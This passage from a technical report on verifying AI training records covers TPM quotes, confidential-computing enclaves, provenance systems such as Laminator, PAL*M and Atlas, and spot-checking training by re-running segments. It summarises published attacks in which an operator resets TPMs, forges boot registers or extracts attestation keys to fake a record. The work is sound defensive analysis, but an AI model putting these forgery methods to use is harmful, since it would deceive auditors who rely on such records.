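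The image's own defenses don't prevent the hypervisor from altering software in memory. Once a block is in memory, dm-verity no longer checks it. Even if the measuring software hashed its own code every minute, the hypervisor could alter the code that does the checking. On a physical server, a peripheral device with direct access to memory could make the same changes unless the processor blocks it. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent the host's software from accessing this memory.

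Whether the approved code was still running three months later therefore depends on the party that controls the hypervisor or the hardware.

### Which machine signed the quote?

A genuine TPM may sign a quote without being in the machine that trained the model. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) calls this problem the *cuckoo attack*. Malicious software on a user's computer forwards the user's requests to a TPM in another machine that the attacker physically controls. That TPM's certificate is still valid because it doesn't identify the machine the TPM is in.

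Suppose a verifier has inspected server A, and the company later replaces A's locked image with its own software. The company trains on M and U on server A and forwards the verifier's nonce to server B, whose TPM it has compromised. B's TPM returns a quote with the approved boot values and the digests of the claimed job. A company with thousands of servers would need to compromise only one TPM, and it could choose the weakest TPM model on the market.

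If server B's TPM and locked image were intact, the quote would still describe a real job on B, and the company would have deceived the verifier only about where the job ran. This matters if, for instance, the verifier wants to account for everything a particular data center did.

Parno uses a small logical model to find the faulty assumption. Without independent information about the TPM, the user has to accept the computer's own report of which TPM it contains:

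CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

The left side means that computer *c* claims to contain TPM *t*, and the right side means that it does. Under the cuckoo attack, the model produces a contradiction. The user's computer is trustworthy because its owner has kept it physically secure, and untrustworthy because its supposed TPM is in the attacker's hands. One remedy is to rely on a trusted person *p* instead:

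TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

Two other remedies don't work. Disconnecting the computer from the network fails if the attacker has already extracted the other TPM's private key and given it to the malicious software. Timing the reply fails because TPMs are slow. A signal traveling at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times in the time a typical TPM of that period took to sign.

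The Trusted Computing Group gives the trusted person's role to the issuer of the platform certificate. The certificate also certifies a trusted path between the TPM and the component that makes the first measurement. A verifier can reject a quote from B if the certificate for B's TPM names a different server from the one the company claims to have used.

But the certificate describes the server as its issuer knew it, and someone may since have moved the TPM or changed the wiring. The certificate also doesn't show that the accelerators in that server did the training, or that the TPM's keys are still secret. A neutral inspector could close some of these gaps by recording each server's AK, sealing the cases before the job and checking the seals afterwards. For a vTPM, the cloud provider takes the manufacturer's place, because only the provider knows which virtual machine each vTPM serves.

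### Published attacks on physical TPMs

Anyone who can reset a discrete TPM without restarting the server can rebuild its registers from measurements of their choice. Kauer reported this weakness in some early TPMs in *OSLO* (2007), and Werling, Zahin and Seifert showed in *Not Discrete Enough* (2025) that it persists with TPM 2.0. They tested a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with an ASRock board, both running Windows 11 with disk encryption that relied on the TPM alone. On each machine they started their own Linux system, reset only the TPM, and recreated the register values of a normal Windows start. The TPM then released the disk key. The attack took less than ten minutes of physical access and used equipment they priced at no more than $5.

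The table combines these results with earlier ones that Werling and colleagues review and with recent work on firmware TPMs.

| Year | Target | Access needed | Result | Fix or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Version 1.1 TPMs | Access to the chip's control register | Reset of the TPM alone, allowing any register value | Kauer proposed using a dynamic root of trust |
| 2018 | The TPM 2.0 design, and tboot, a program for measured starts on Intel machines | Control of power management | Reset and forged register values | Patches for tboot; researchers reported the design flaw to manufacturers |
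| 2019 | Discrete TPMs | Physical access to the bus | Disk keys readable in transit | Encrypted TPM sessions |
| 2020 | Intel firmware TPMs and STMicroelectronics chips | Timing of signatures | Signing times that depended on secret data | Firmware updates from both companies |
| 2023 | AMD firmware TPMs | Several hours of physical access | Access to the secrets inside the TPM | No confirmed fix |
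| 2024 | Discrete TPMs | Software only | Reset of the TPM, followed by a false history | No confirmed fix |
| 2025 | Discrete TPMs in a laptop and a desktop | Less than ten minutes of physical access | Recreated boot registers and a released disk key | Researchers advised a PIN, or a TPM inside the main processor |
| 2026 | Firmware TPMs in AMD and Intel PCs | Physical access to a flash chip | Old TPM state restored, which defeated limits on PIN guesses | Root causes unfixed at publication |

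Of these attacks, resets threaten a training record most directly because they affect the boot registers as well as the training registers. A company could start its own system, reset the TPM, and extend the boot registers with the approved image's digests, which it can read from an ordinary event log. It could then add any training digests it liked, and the quote would pass. The 2025 experiment released a disk key rather than producing a quote, but a quote reports the same registers.

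The verifier can detect such a reset from resetCount if it already has a quote from the same run. But if the company resets the TPM before the verifier's first request, the count looks like that of any server that has restarted a few times. The 2024 result needed no physical access, so root access alone may be enough to forge the boot registers on an affected machine.

Most defenses that help against a thief don't help against the operator. A PIN protects a stolen laptop, but a company that falsifies its own records knows the PIN. Encrypted sessions hide data on the bus from an eavesdropper and can also reveal changes to a digest in transit, but Werling and colleagues point out that an attacker who has started their own operating system can open a legitimate session after the reset.

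Eavesdropping on the bus does little harm by itself to a training record because the digests aren't secret. The greater risk is that the bus gives an attacker a way into the host. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* found memory-corruption flaws in many of the drivers that connect an operating system to its TPM. A device on the bus might exploit such a flaw by sending malformed replies, and so change a locked image after it had started.

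The Trusted Computing Group's draft profile for PCs requires board makers to connect a discrete TPM's reset line to the platform's reset line, so that nobody can reset one without the other. This helps against a remote attacker, but a company that owns the board can change the connection.

### Are firmware TPMs safer?

Werling and colleagues recommend putting the TPM inside the main processor or its chipset, because this removes the exposed bus. They acknowledge attacks on firmware TPMs but consider them harder to carry out. That is probably right for a thief with a few minutes, but a company has its servers for years and can practice on spare ones.

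*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that disturbed the voltage of AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors to expose the cryptographic data stored in their firmware TPM. The attack takes about $200 of equipment and several hours of physical access, according to *AMD TPM Exploit*, a summary from the security research network SoS-VO. With an attestation key from that data, a company could sign a quote over any register values on an ordinary computer, and no later change to the server would reveal the forgery.

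Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, found another weakness. A firmware TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it stores its state in encrypted form on the flash chip that also holds the computer's firmware. An attacker can't read or edit that state, but may be able to replace it with an older copy. Many newer PCs guard against this with counters in the flash chip that should only go up. The researchers got around the counters in two ways:

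- AMD's processor never checked that the counter had gone up, so a small circuit board between the two chips could block the increase.
- Flash chips from Winbond revealed their authentication key when the researchers disturbed the voltage, which let them forge counter values on an Intel laptop.

Two AMD desktops without such counters accepted an old copy with no further trick. Every Intel machine in the tests rejected a simple replacement.

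In the experiments, restoring the TPM's allowance of wrong PINs after each restart cut the time needed to guess a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to at most 40 hours. AMD and Winbond had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared, and Microsoft planned only to recommend longer PINs.

Werling and colleagues' result casts doubt on the reset counters, although they didn't forge a quote. A TPM has to keep resetCount while the power is off, so its stored state must include the count. Restoring an old copy of that state might therefore restore an old count and let a company hide a restart that erased a checkpoint digest. This inference would have to be tested. Both this work and the 2025 study used laptops and desktops, so they don't show how many training servers have the same flaws.

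### What TPM certification covers

An independent laboratory can evaluate a TPM against a *protection profile*, a standard list of threats and requirements. The current one for PCs is the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (December 2025). It requires the TPM to resist physical tampering, and its possible attackers include hostile users of the device, which would include a dishonest operator. It also requires vulnerability testing at level 4 of 5 (AVA_VAN.4), which assumes an attacker with moderate skill and resources. In 2008, by contrast, Parno wrote that the TPM specification gave no guarantee against determined hardware attacks.

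The profile covers the TPM's hardware, firmware and manuals, and describes the TPM as "a passive device controlled by the software running on the computer system". The platform must supply the values to measure, and its developer must prevent untrusted programs from claiming a privileged locality. The evaluation covers the TPM only up to its delivery to the computer's manufacturer, before anyone connects it to a board.

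A certified chip could still sign a false record. In the 2025 experiment, the TPM set its registers to zero after a reset, as the standard requires, and then recorded the digests that the host sent. Nobody opened the chip or read its memory. Certification makes it less likely that a company can extract an attestation key from a discrete TPM, but it doesn't prevent the company from resetting the chip through the surrounding circuit.

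### When an independent provider is enough

A rented vTPM may give better evidence than a certified chip in the developer's own server, because the developer doesn't control it. This is so even though a vTPM is only software, and in that respect the weakest kind of TPM. To falsify the record, the developer would need to get help from the provider's staff, break into the hypervisor or find a flaw in the image. The provider would be harmed if falsification were exposed, because its other customers rely on the same attestation service.

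A valid quote can be much stronger evidence when the provider, rather than the developer, runs the vTPM. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest developer always gets a valid quote and a dishonest one has a 2 percent chance of arranging a false quote through the provider. A valid quote then multiplies the odds that the training claim is true by 1 / 0.02 = 50. If the developer runs its own vTPM, the multiplier is close to 1, because a dishonest developer can almost always produce a false quote.

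In many disputes about a model's origin, the provider has no reason to cheat. It usually has no stake in the answer when a hospital asks a small supplier which base model it fine-tuned, a customer asks whether a contractor used only licensed data, or a developer checks its own employees' work. In these cases, a verifier can reasonably accept the provider's vTPM if the locked image is sound.

The separation between developer and cloud provider is weaker for the largest models. Some developers own their data centers or belong to the same company as a cloud provider, and others rent from a provider that has invested in them. A verifier should find out who employs the hypervisor's administrators, because a separate company name on the certificate doesn't prove separate interests. A government could also order both companies to cooperate, so even an independent provider offers less assurance to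 a foreign state checking compliance with an AI training agreement.

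## What changes when the digests are bound to a key or report inside a trusted execution environment?

Renting from an independent provider prevents the developer from accessing the memory of its own virtual machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to do the same even if the developer runs the hypervisor, because the processor blocks the host's software from accessing that memory. In this section, the operator controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and disks, but we assume at first that it doesn't attack the hardware.

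Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, called an *enclave*. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. All three encrypt the protected memory and produce a *launch measurement*, a digest of that memory's initial contents. Software inside the TEE can request a signed report that includes this measurement.

Under TDX, a module supplied by Intel fills in the report, and the processor adds an authentication code computed with a key that no software can read. The report then passes through the hypervisor to Intel's *quoting enclave*, which checks the authentication code and signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. The check fails if the hypervisor has changed the report. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor signs the report.

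The main difference is that any program with access to a server's TPM can fill a register and ask for a quote, whereas only software inside a TEE can get a report with that TEE's launch measurement.

### Report data, runtime registers and signing keys

The simplest way to bind digests to a TEE is to put their hash in the report. Reports from TDX and SEV-SNP have a 64-byte field for the caller's data, much like the extraData field in a TPM quote. For a job with configuration digest *c*, manifest digest *m*, final checkpoint digest *k* and a verifier's nonce *n*, the software could fill it with

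H(n || c || m || k)

The verifier receives the digests separately and recomputes the hash. This suits a job that needs only one report at the end. The hardware keeps no record of earlier reports, so the software has to preserve the order of a longer history.

TDX can also preserve the order itself. It gives each confidential virtual machine four *runtime measurement registers* (RTMRs), which software extends like PCRs but with a 384-bit hash. By convention, the firmware and operating system use the first three, and applications use the last. A report contains all four and the launch measurement, and software can't reset the registers without starting a new virtual machine, so the verifier can replay an event log in the usual way. SEV-SNP has no such registers, but a developer can run a vTPM inside the confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than its operating system. The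 launch measurement then covers the vTPM's code, and a hardware report can authenticate its attestation key.

A TDX report has no counterpart to the TPM's resetCount, so the operator could run several copies of the image and publish the most convenient history. To prevent this, the verifier needs a way to identify one running copy, such as a signing key created inside the TEE.

### From the hardware key to the digests

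With a TEE-held key, the hardware vouches for the key once, and the key then signs the digests:

1. Intel or AMD certifies that a hardware key belongs to a genuine processor.
2. The TEE starts, and the hardware records its launch measurement *x*.
3. The measuring software generates a key pair in protected memory and keeps the private half there.
4. The software requests a report with H(p || n) in the caller's field, where *p* is the public half of the key pair.
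5. The verifier checks the vendor's certificate and the report's signature, compares *x* with the reference value of a known image, and recomputes H(p || n).
6. As the job proceeds, the software signs *c*, *m* and each checkpoint's digest. The verifier checks these signatures with *p*.

The result is a chain:

hardware key → launch measurement x → signing key p → digests c, m, k₁, k₂, k₃

The first link depends on the vendor, and the other two depend on the measured code. The report shows only that software inside the TEE supplied the hash of *p*. If the image read *p* from a settings file, the operator could put its own public key in that file and sign false digests outside the TEE. The verifier has to confirm from the image's source code that the software generates the signing key itself, never exports it, and signs only digests it has computed from the job's files.

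On many confidential virtual machines, the launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware, which then measures the kernel into the runtime registers or a vTPM. In that case *x* alone doesn't identify the measuring software, and the verifier has to follow the measurements from the firmware through to the contents of the disk.

Signatures alone don't show the order of records, so each signed record should include a counter and the hash of the previous record. If the verifier receives *p* before training begins, the operator also has to commit to one running copy, because a restart destroys the private key and the new copy's key doesn't match *p*.

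*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) compares the time each kind of signature takes on an Intel server. A hardware report took between 23 and 32 milliseconds, and a signature with a key already held in the enclave took at most 5 milliseconds. The difference is important for a service that signs every response, but not for a job that saves a checkpoint once an hour.

A TEE-held key also adds a secret that the operator can try to steal. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) argues that TEE designs often depend on confidentiality even when the user wants only integrity. *Side-channel* attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing, have repeatedly leaked data from TEEs, and anyone who learned the signing key could sign any digests. The paper proposes an environment called an *exclave* whose software holds no secrets. A hardware key that software can't reach,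 such as one kept in a security processor, signs each record.

When a training record has few digests, this is a reason to put them directly in hardware reports. Doing so doesn't remove the risk on Intel's systems, where the quoting enclave holds its own signing key in protected memory.

### Isolation and known code

A TEE prevents several attacks that the hypervisor could still carry out against a locked image. The host can't swap a batch of the declared data set M for benchmark questions from U after the software has hashed it in protected memory. It can't change the measuring software so that it skips a file. It also can't use the signing key or get a report with measurement *x* for a machine that started with different code.

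But this protects the software from the host, not from someone inside the TEE. Suppose the operator of Run B, who declared only M but also trained on U, starts a confidential virtual machine from a standard Linux image and logs in as root. The operator can then request a report with any hash in the caller's field, extend an RTMR with any digest, read the signing key from memory, and give U to the training program. The launch measurement is still *x*, because the machine started from that image.

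The verifier then has the same problem as with a plain TPM, because an honest and a dishonest operator can produce the same valid record. The hardware's signature proves that a particular image started in isolation. The meaning of the digests depends on what that image lets people do, so the image has to meet the same conditions as a locked image on a TPM.

Cloud customers usually rent confidential virtual machines for protection from the provider. They trust their own administrators, so they have no reason to block their own access. With a training record, however, the customer is the party that might lie, so a statement that a model "trained in a confidential virtual machine" proves little until the verifier has examined the image.

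### Measuring a job inside an enclave

Duddu and colleagues' system, Laminator, shows how small the measured code's interface can be. It runs training and evaluation in an SGX enclave to produce signed versions of the documents that accompany models and data sets. Laminator uses Gramine, a tool that runs unmodified programs inside enclaves:

1. When someone builds the enclave, Gramine hashes Python, the PyTorch training library and Laminator's measuring script. These hashes become part of the launch measurement.
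2. At run time, a modified file-opening function reads each input into the enclave's memory and hashes it in the same operation. The host can't swap the file between the hash and its use.
3. The enclave trains the model and hashes the result.
4. The script writes a short statement with the digests of the data set, the model's architecture, the training configuration and the finished model. It puts the statement's hash in the report's user-data field.

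The verifier has a list that maps each approved enclave's launch measurement to the kind of statement the enclave may issue. An enclave approved to report a model's accuracy therefore can't issue a valid statement about how the model was trained. In the prototype, this list is part of the verifier's code, but Duddu and colleagues also allow for signed endorsements of new enclaves.

Laminator can attest how a model was trained, how accurate, fair and robust it is on test data, and how attributes such as sex are distributed in a data set. It can also attest that a model produced a particular output from a particular input. Duddu and colleagues tested it on census records, face images and film reviews. Measurement and attestation added at most 0.32 percent to the time needed for training, at most 0.35 percent for accuracy tests, and 0.36 to 2.05 percent for data set analysis. They added 39 to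 3,955 percent to the time for a single prediction, because the prediction itself took so little time.

These percentages compare Laminator with the same work done inside a TEE without measurement. The training ran only on the CPU, and the largest film-review model, with fewer than 2 million parameters, took about 59 hours to train. Larger models need GPUs and data sets that don't fit in protected memory.

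### Data that the job reads in random order

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator's approach to language models, using a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. It covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), evaluation and chat sessions. For each operation, the software combines the operation's name, a challenge such as a time stamp, and the measurements of the inputs and outputs, then binds them to the report through the report's data field. For training, the inputs are the data set, the architecture, the configuration and the tokenizer.

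Large data sets usually stay on a disk that the host controls, so the software hashes each record as it enters protected memory. However, training programs sample records in random order, and a hash chain gives a different result for each order.

PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash*, which depends on which records the software read but not on their order. The software converts each record and its index into a large number and multiplies the numbers together. For a data set with records d₁, d₂ and d₃, the result is

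h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × h(d₃ || 3) mod q

Here *h* turns its input into a number, and "mod *q*" means taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime *q*, which has 2,048 bits in the prototype. The software needs to store only the running product. If the job also reads a record *u* from U through this data loader, the product gains another factor and no longer matches the value for M.

The index stops the host from reordering the records. Suppose the program asks for record 1 and the host supplies d₃, then returns d₁ when the program asks for record 3. Without the index, the final product would be unchanged. With it, the software computes h(d₃ || 1) and h(d₁ || 3), and the product no longer matches. The product doesn't depend on the random order in which the program requests the records, so a verifier who cares about that order has to rely on the sampling code and its recorded seed.

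Chantasantitam and colleagues designed this method for operations that read every record exactly once. If a job uses only part of a data set, they suggest a Merkle tree instead, which takes longer for each lookup. The formula suggests that the method could also be used to detect an operator who understates its computation by reporting one pass instead of two. Two complete passes would include every factor twice, so the recorded value would be the square of the value for one pass and would not match the claim.

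The publisher of a data set will probably provide an ordinary SHA-256 digest rather than a multiset hash, so PAL\*M can produce a separate *proof of binding*, in which the measured software reads the data set and reports both values. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a large collection of books. At the same speed the full collection would take more than nine hours, but the proof can be reused for every later job that uses the data.

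The prototype gave the following overheads, as shares of each operation's total time:

| Operation | Data set in protected memory | Data set read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.10–0.19% | 1.40–2.27% |
| Evaluating the same three models | 0.13–2.46% | 0.17–11.24% |
| Preparing text for training | 0.44% | 37.64% |
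| Computing statistics on a data set | 0.021% | 42.50% |

Reading from disk takes longer because every record requires a multiplication with very large numbers, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds. This adds little to the time of a training step but a lot to that of a simple word count. A version based on elliptic curves, which use smaller numbers, reduced the measurement overhead of computing statistics by 47 percent.

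Measurement and attestation took between 3.8 and 11.4 percent of the total time of 50-prompt chat sessions. The highest figure is slightly above the 11 percent limit that the paper's abstract gives for common operations. None of these figures includes the overhead of TDX itself, since the baseline also ran in a TDX machine.

The hashing time per record looks manageable for much larger jobs. A data set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 14.6 billion records of 1,024 tokens, the length used in the GPT-2 test. At 2.44 milliseconds each, hashing them would take one processor core about 414 days. Split across 128 machines using one core each, the work would take a little over three days of a three-month run. This is an extrapolation, and nobody has tested PAL\*M at that scale.

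Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. Tamarin confirmed the security properties they specified, including that no one could change the measurements without the verifier noticing. They assumed in the model that the TDX module, the quoting enclave and PAL\*M's own software behave correctly, so the proof doesn't cover mistakes in the Python code that does the measuring.

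### Why the GPU needs protection too

Without a protected GPU, the hardware key's signature on the digests doesn't prove that the weights came from training on M. The software in the TEE reads M, hashes it and sends a batch to the GPU. The host can read and change an ordinary GPU's memory, so it could replace the batch with questions from U or alter the weights directly. The TEE would then hash and sign the changed weights that the GPU returns, so every digest would be correct even though the training claim was false.

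Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode that protects its memory from the host and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the TEE. PAL\*M uses a signed token and a *secure session* as evidence about the GPU. The token describes the GPU's firmware, driver and configuration, which the verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. The session is set up when the confidential virtual machine starts, and its encryption keys tie all later traffic to the GPU that supplied the token. Without the session, the token would show that a genuine protected GPU exists, but the job might run on a different one.

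Duddu and colleagues also mention an approach where the TEE sends parts of the calculation to an ordinary GPU and uses cryptography to check the results. The extra checks and data transfers make this slower than using a GPU with its own protection.

### Linking several jobs and many machines

A signed record of one job doesn't show where its inputs came from, such as the base model in an AICert job. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a framework from Intel Labs that links the stages of a model's history so that a verifier can trace it. Software in a TEE hashes every input and output, then signs the record with a key generated in that TEE. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. If the base model has no acceptable record, the verifier can see where the chain breaks.

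Atlas publishes the records in a *transparency log*, a public list in which nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. Its prototype used TDX to fine-tune two language models and added less than 8 percent to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues identify GPU attestation as a remaining gap. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas hashes whole files, so the host could change data that the job has not yet sampled.

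When many machines train one model, each has to produce a report and, as with locked images, check the others before it accepts their updates. A replacement machine has to pass the same checks. Every GPU also needs its own evidence and a secure session. Encryption and integrity checks have to cover all traffic between the machines, including direct traffic between GPUs, because the host could otherwise change an update in transit.

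The multiset hash lets the verifier multiply the machines' results to get the value for the whole of M, as long as each machine uses its records' indices in the full data set. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work because the complexity of verification and the effect of corrupted machines need more study.

Guo and colleagues tested VerifiableFL, a design for several parties, on a different kind of training called *federated learning*, in which organizations train on their own data and send only model updates to a central party. A report made at machine startup shows that training began in a known state, but not whether a participant later skipped a step such as removing personal data. VerifiableFL therefore creates a signed record for every transformation, binding its inputs, code and output. An auditor joins the records into a graph that ends at the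 final model. VerifiableFL added less than 10 percent to training time for three models, including GPT-2.

### Faulty code and trust in the vendor

A TEE protects incorrect measuring software just as well as correct software. If the program hashes the training files but also lets a plug-in download more data, its report will have the approved launch measurement but an incomplete list of inputs. Duddu and colleagues give another example, in which a developer attests that it used a privacy-protecting training method. The attestation can show that the approved code ran, but not that the code implements the method correctly.

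The vendor's role is harder to check from outside. The verifier relies on Intel or AMD to design the isolation correctly, keep its certification keys safe and certify only genuine processors. With a confidential GPU, the verifier also relies on Nvidia. A vendor that certified a false key, perhaps under a government's orders, could make any training record look genuine.

Two results from 2026 show that design errors can also let a host forge reports using only software. *Fabricked*, an attack by ETH Zurich researchers, let a malicious host pass off an altered image as a trusted one. It worked on AMD's recent Zen 5 server processors and succeeded in every attempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD assigned the flaw an official identifier and listed firmware updates for three processor generations.

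The other result, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), concerns EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. AMD ties each chip's report-signing key to its firmware version so that a verifier can reject outdated firmware. The researchers extracted the secret seed behind these keys, which undermines that check on the affected chips. A verifier should therefore check the processor's generation as well as its reported firmware version, and may have to reject a whole generation.

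### Physical attacks

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed several times that someone with physical access to a server can defeat its TEE by placing a device between the processor and the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the 2025 attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. Fixing it would require hardware changes.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) bears most directly on training records. It reports that the team used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With those keys, they could sign reports for code that never ran in a TEE. They also presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads without TEE protection while passing Nvidia's check. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from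 software inside a confidential virtual machine, where a training record's TEE-held key would be.

In September 2026, *DDRop* by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another attack that can forge reports on TDX. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP and uses a device that costs less than $200.

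The vendors regard these attacks as outside what their products promise:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025), which could reach SGX attestation keys | Intel planned no official vulnerability entry, but said an existing memory-integrity feature on newer processors gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel kept such attacks out of scope, and AMD planned no mitigations |
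| DDRop (2026) | Intel and AMD both said that the attack falls outside their threat models |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) contain the companies' responses to TEE.fail. The first of Intel's responses comes from a notice in which Intel also advises anyone relying on a TEE to find out how well its owner protects the hardware.

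This position is reasonable for a customer who rents from a well-guarded data center. It doesn't help a verifier if the developer owns the servers, because the developer can open them at any time. With one extracted attestation key, the developer could produce records for jobs that never ran, even years later. Reports signed with that key would still be good evidence only if an independent party had received and dated them before the key was extracted.

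A TEE report also doesn't show where the processor is, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the verifier match the report with a TPM quote signed by the cloud provider. The quote shows that the confidential virtual machine runs on the provider's hardware, out of the developer's physical reach. According to Chuang and colleagues, some TEE services are introducing similar location checks or lists of approved processors.

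The server is in an independent provider's building, which keeps the developer away from the hardware, and the TEE prevents the provider's ordinary administrators from accessing the job's memory. To falsify the record, the developer would need either a flaw in the TEE or the image, or help from someone at the provider who could physically attack the server.

The table compares what an operator could do under each arrangement. The first column assumes the operator has root access to the system that runs the training. A properly locked image would prevent that access under the last two arrangements as well. The table also assumes a vTPM that the guest operating system can't alter.

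| Arrangement | Operator has root access | Operator controls the hypervisor | Operator has physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TPM | Can record any digests | Can record any digests, and can rewrite the registers if it runs the vTPM | Can also reset a vulnerable TPM or extract its keys |
| TPM with a locked image | The image has to prevent root access, or the record is no better than with a plain TPM | Can change the image's memory after it starts | Can change memory, or reset a vulnerable TPM and recreate the approved boot values |
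| vTPM inside a confidential virtual machine | Can add false digests, but can't remove earlier ones without a restart | Can't alter the record unless the TEE has a flaw such as Fabricked | Can forge the hardware report on vulnerable processors |
| TEE-held key | Can sign any digests | Can't use the key or alter the code unless the TEE has a flaw such as Fabricked | Can forge the hardware report or extract the signing key on vulnerable processors |

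## Can recorded digests be checked by re-running parts of the training?

Locked images and TEEs make a training record believable by restricting the software that writes it. A verifier can also check the record without trusting that software, by re-running part of the training. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the training code, the next batches of data and the random seeds can compute the next checkpoint. If its digest matches the next one in the log, the declared training leads from one checkpoint to the other, no matter who sent the digests to the TPM.

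Checking every checkpoint this way would mean repeating the whole job. The verifier can instead re-run a sample, provided the operator doesn't know in advance which parts it will choose.

### Committing before the verifier chooses

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed such a scheme using a hash tree, another name for a Merkle tree. The tree covers the network's design, the training procedure and the digests of the training data. For each checkpoint, it also covers the weights, the number of training steps so far and the list of examples that the job uses before the next checkpoint. The developer signs the root. The scheme doesn't use a TPM, but it needs little change to work with a register:

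1. The operator extends the digests of the configuration, the manifest and each checkpoint. The configuration has to fix the random seeds and the order of the batches. Each checkpoint has to include the optimizer's data, because the next update depends on it.
2. The verifier obtains a quote that covers all these digests.
3. The verifier picks some *segments* at random. A segment is the training between two neighboring checkpoints.
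4. For each chosen segment, the operator hands over the starting checkpoint and the batches. The verifier hashes the checkpoint, compares the result with the log, and uses Merkle proofs to check the batches against the manifest.
5. The verifier runs the segment on its own hardware and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint.

An operator who knew in advance which segments the verifier would re-run could carry out those segments honestly and invent the rest. The quote rules this out because the register already held every digest before the verifier chose, so the operator can't substitute a better checkpoint when the verifier picks a false segment. The verifier must count a failure to produce a chosen checkpoint as a failed check, because otherwise the operator could claim to have lost every file that would expose it.

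This procedure can expose Run B, whose operator declared the data set M but also trained on the benchmark questions U. If the verifier re-runs a segment that used U, training on the declared batches from M, its weights will differ from the operator's. The verifier doesn't need to trust any software on the operator's machine, but it does have to pick a segment that used U.

### How many segments the verifier has to re-run

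Suppose a job has n segments, of which k are false, and the verifier re-runs m of them. Each random pick misses the false segments with probability 1 − k/n, so the chance that at least one pick hits a false segment is about

1 − (1 − k/n)^m

If 1 percent of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300, the formula gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. It allows the verifier to pick the same segment twice, which makes little difference when n is much larger than m. The percentages in the table assume no repeats.

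| Segments in the job | False segments | Segments re-run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 95% |

The 2,500-segment example is Berghoff's. A single false segment is very hard to find by sampling, because the chance of detecting it equals the share of the job that the verifier re-runs.

The effect on the verifier's confidence varies just as widely. If an honest job always passes, passing all 300 checks in the 95 percent case multiplies the odds of a true claim over one whose record is 1 percent false by about 20. In the case with one false segment, passing all 100 checks multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

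The operator of Run B may need only one false segment. U is 10 MB, or 2.5 million tokens at 4 bytes per token. A large job may process more than that in a single training step, so all of U could fit into one of the roughly 2,000 segments between hourly checkpoints. The model might not learn much from reading U once, but the operator could repeat it within that segment.

Berghoff points out that the operator can also lie about how many steps a segment contains, recording an ordinary number while training for much longer on undeclared data. The verifier discovers this only if it re-runs that segment. It could favor segments where the weights changed unusually much, but the operator could spread the change across the recorded weights of several neighboring checkpoints. The neighboring segments would then be false too, so a random sample would be more likely to include a false one. Frequent quotes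 would limit the time available for the extra steps, unless the operator had already run them on another machine.

Re-running 300 of 10,000 segments repeats 3 percent of the job. For the job of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations described earlier, that is about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 130,000 hours on one accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The verifier also needs enough accelerators to hold the model, and a 980 GB checkpoint alone requires thirteen with 80 GB of memory each.

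### When an honest re-run gives different numbers

A mismatch between digests doesn't prove fraud, because accelerators may add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

One solution is to compare the weights themselves and accept small differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built such a scheme in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly to settle disputes over stolen models. The developer logs the weights at intervals, along with the data used. The verifier repeats some of the training steps and accepts them if its weights are close enough to the logged ones, as set by a threshold. To save computation, it can check only the largest updates, which Jia and colleagues expected to reveal gaps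 in a forged history. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

That argument didn't hold up. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the original researchers, reports that a counterexample published earlier by Zhang and colleagues worked only when the verifier used loose settings. The paper's own attacks worked under a range of settings and needed a fraction of the computation.

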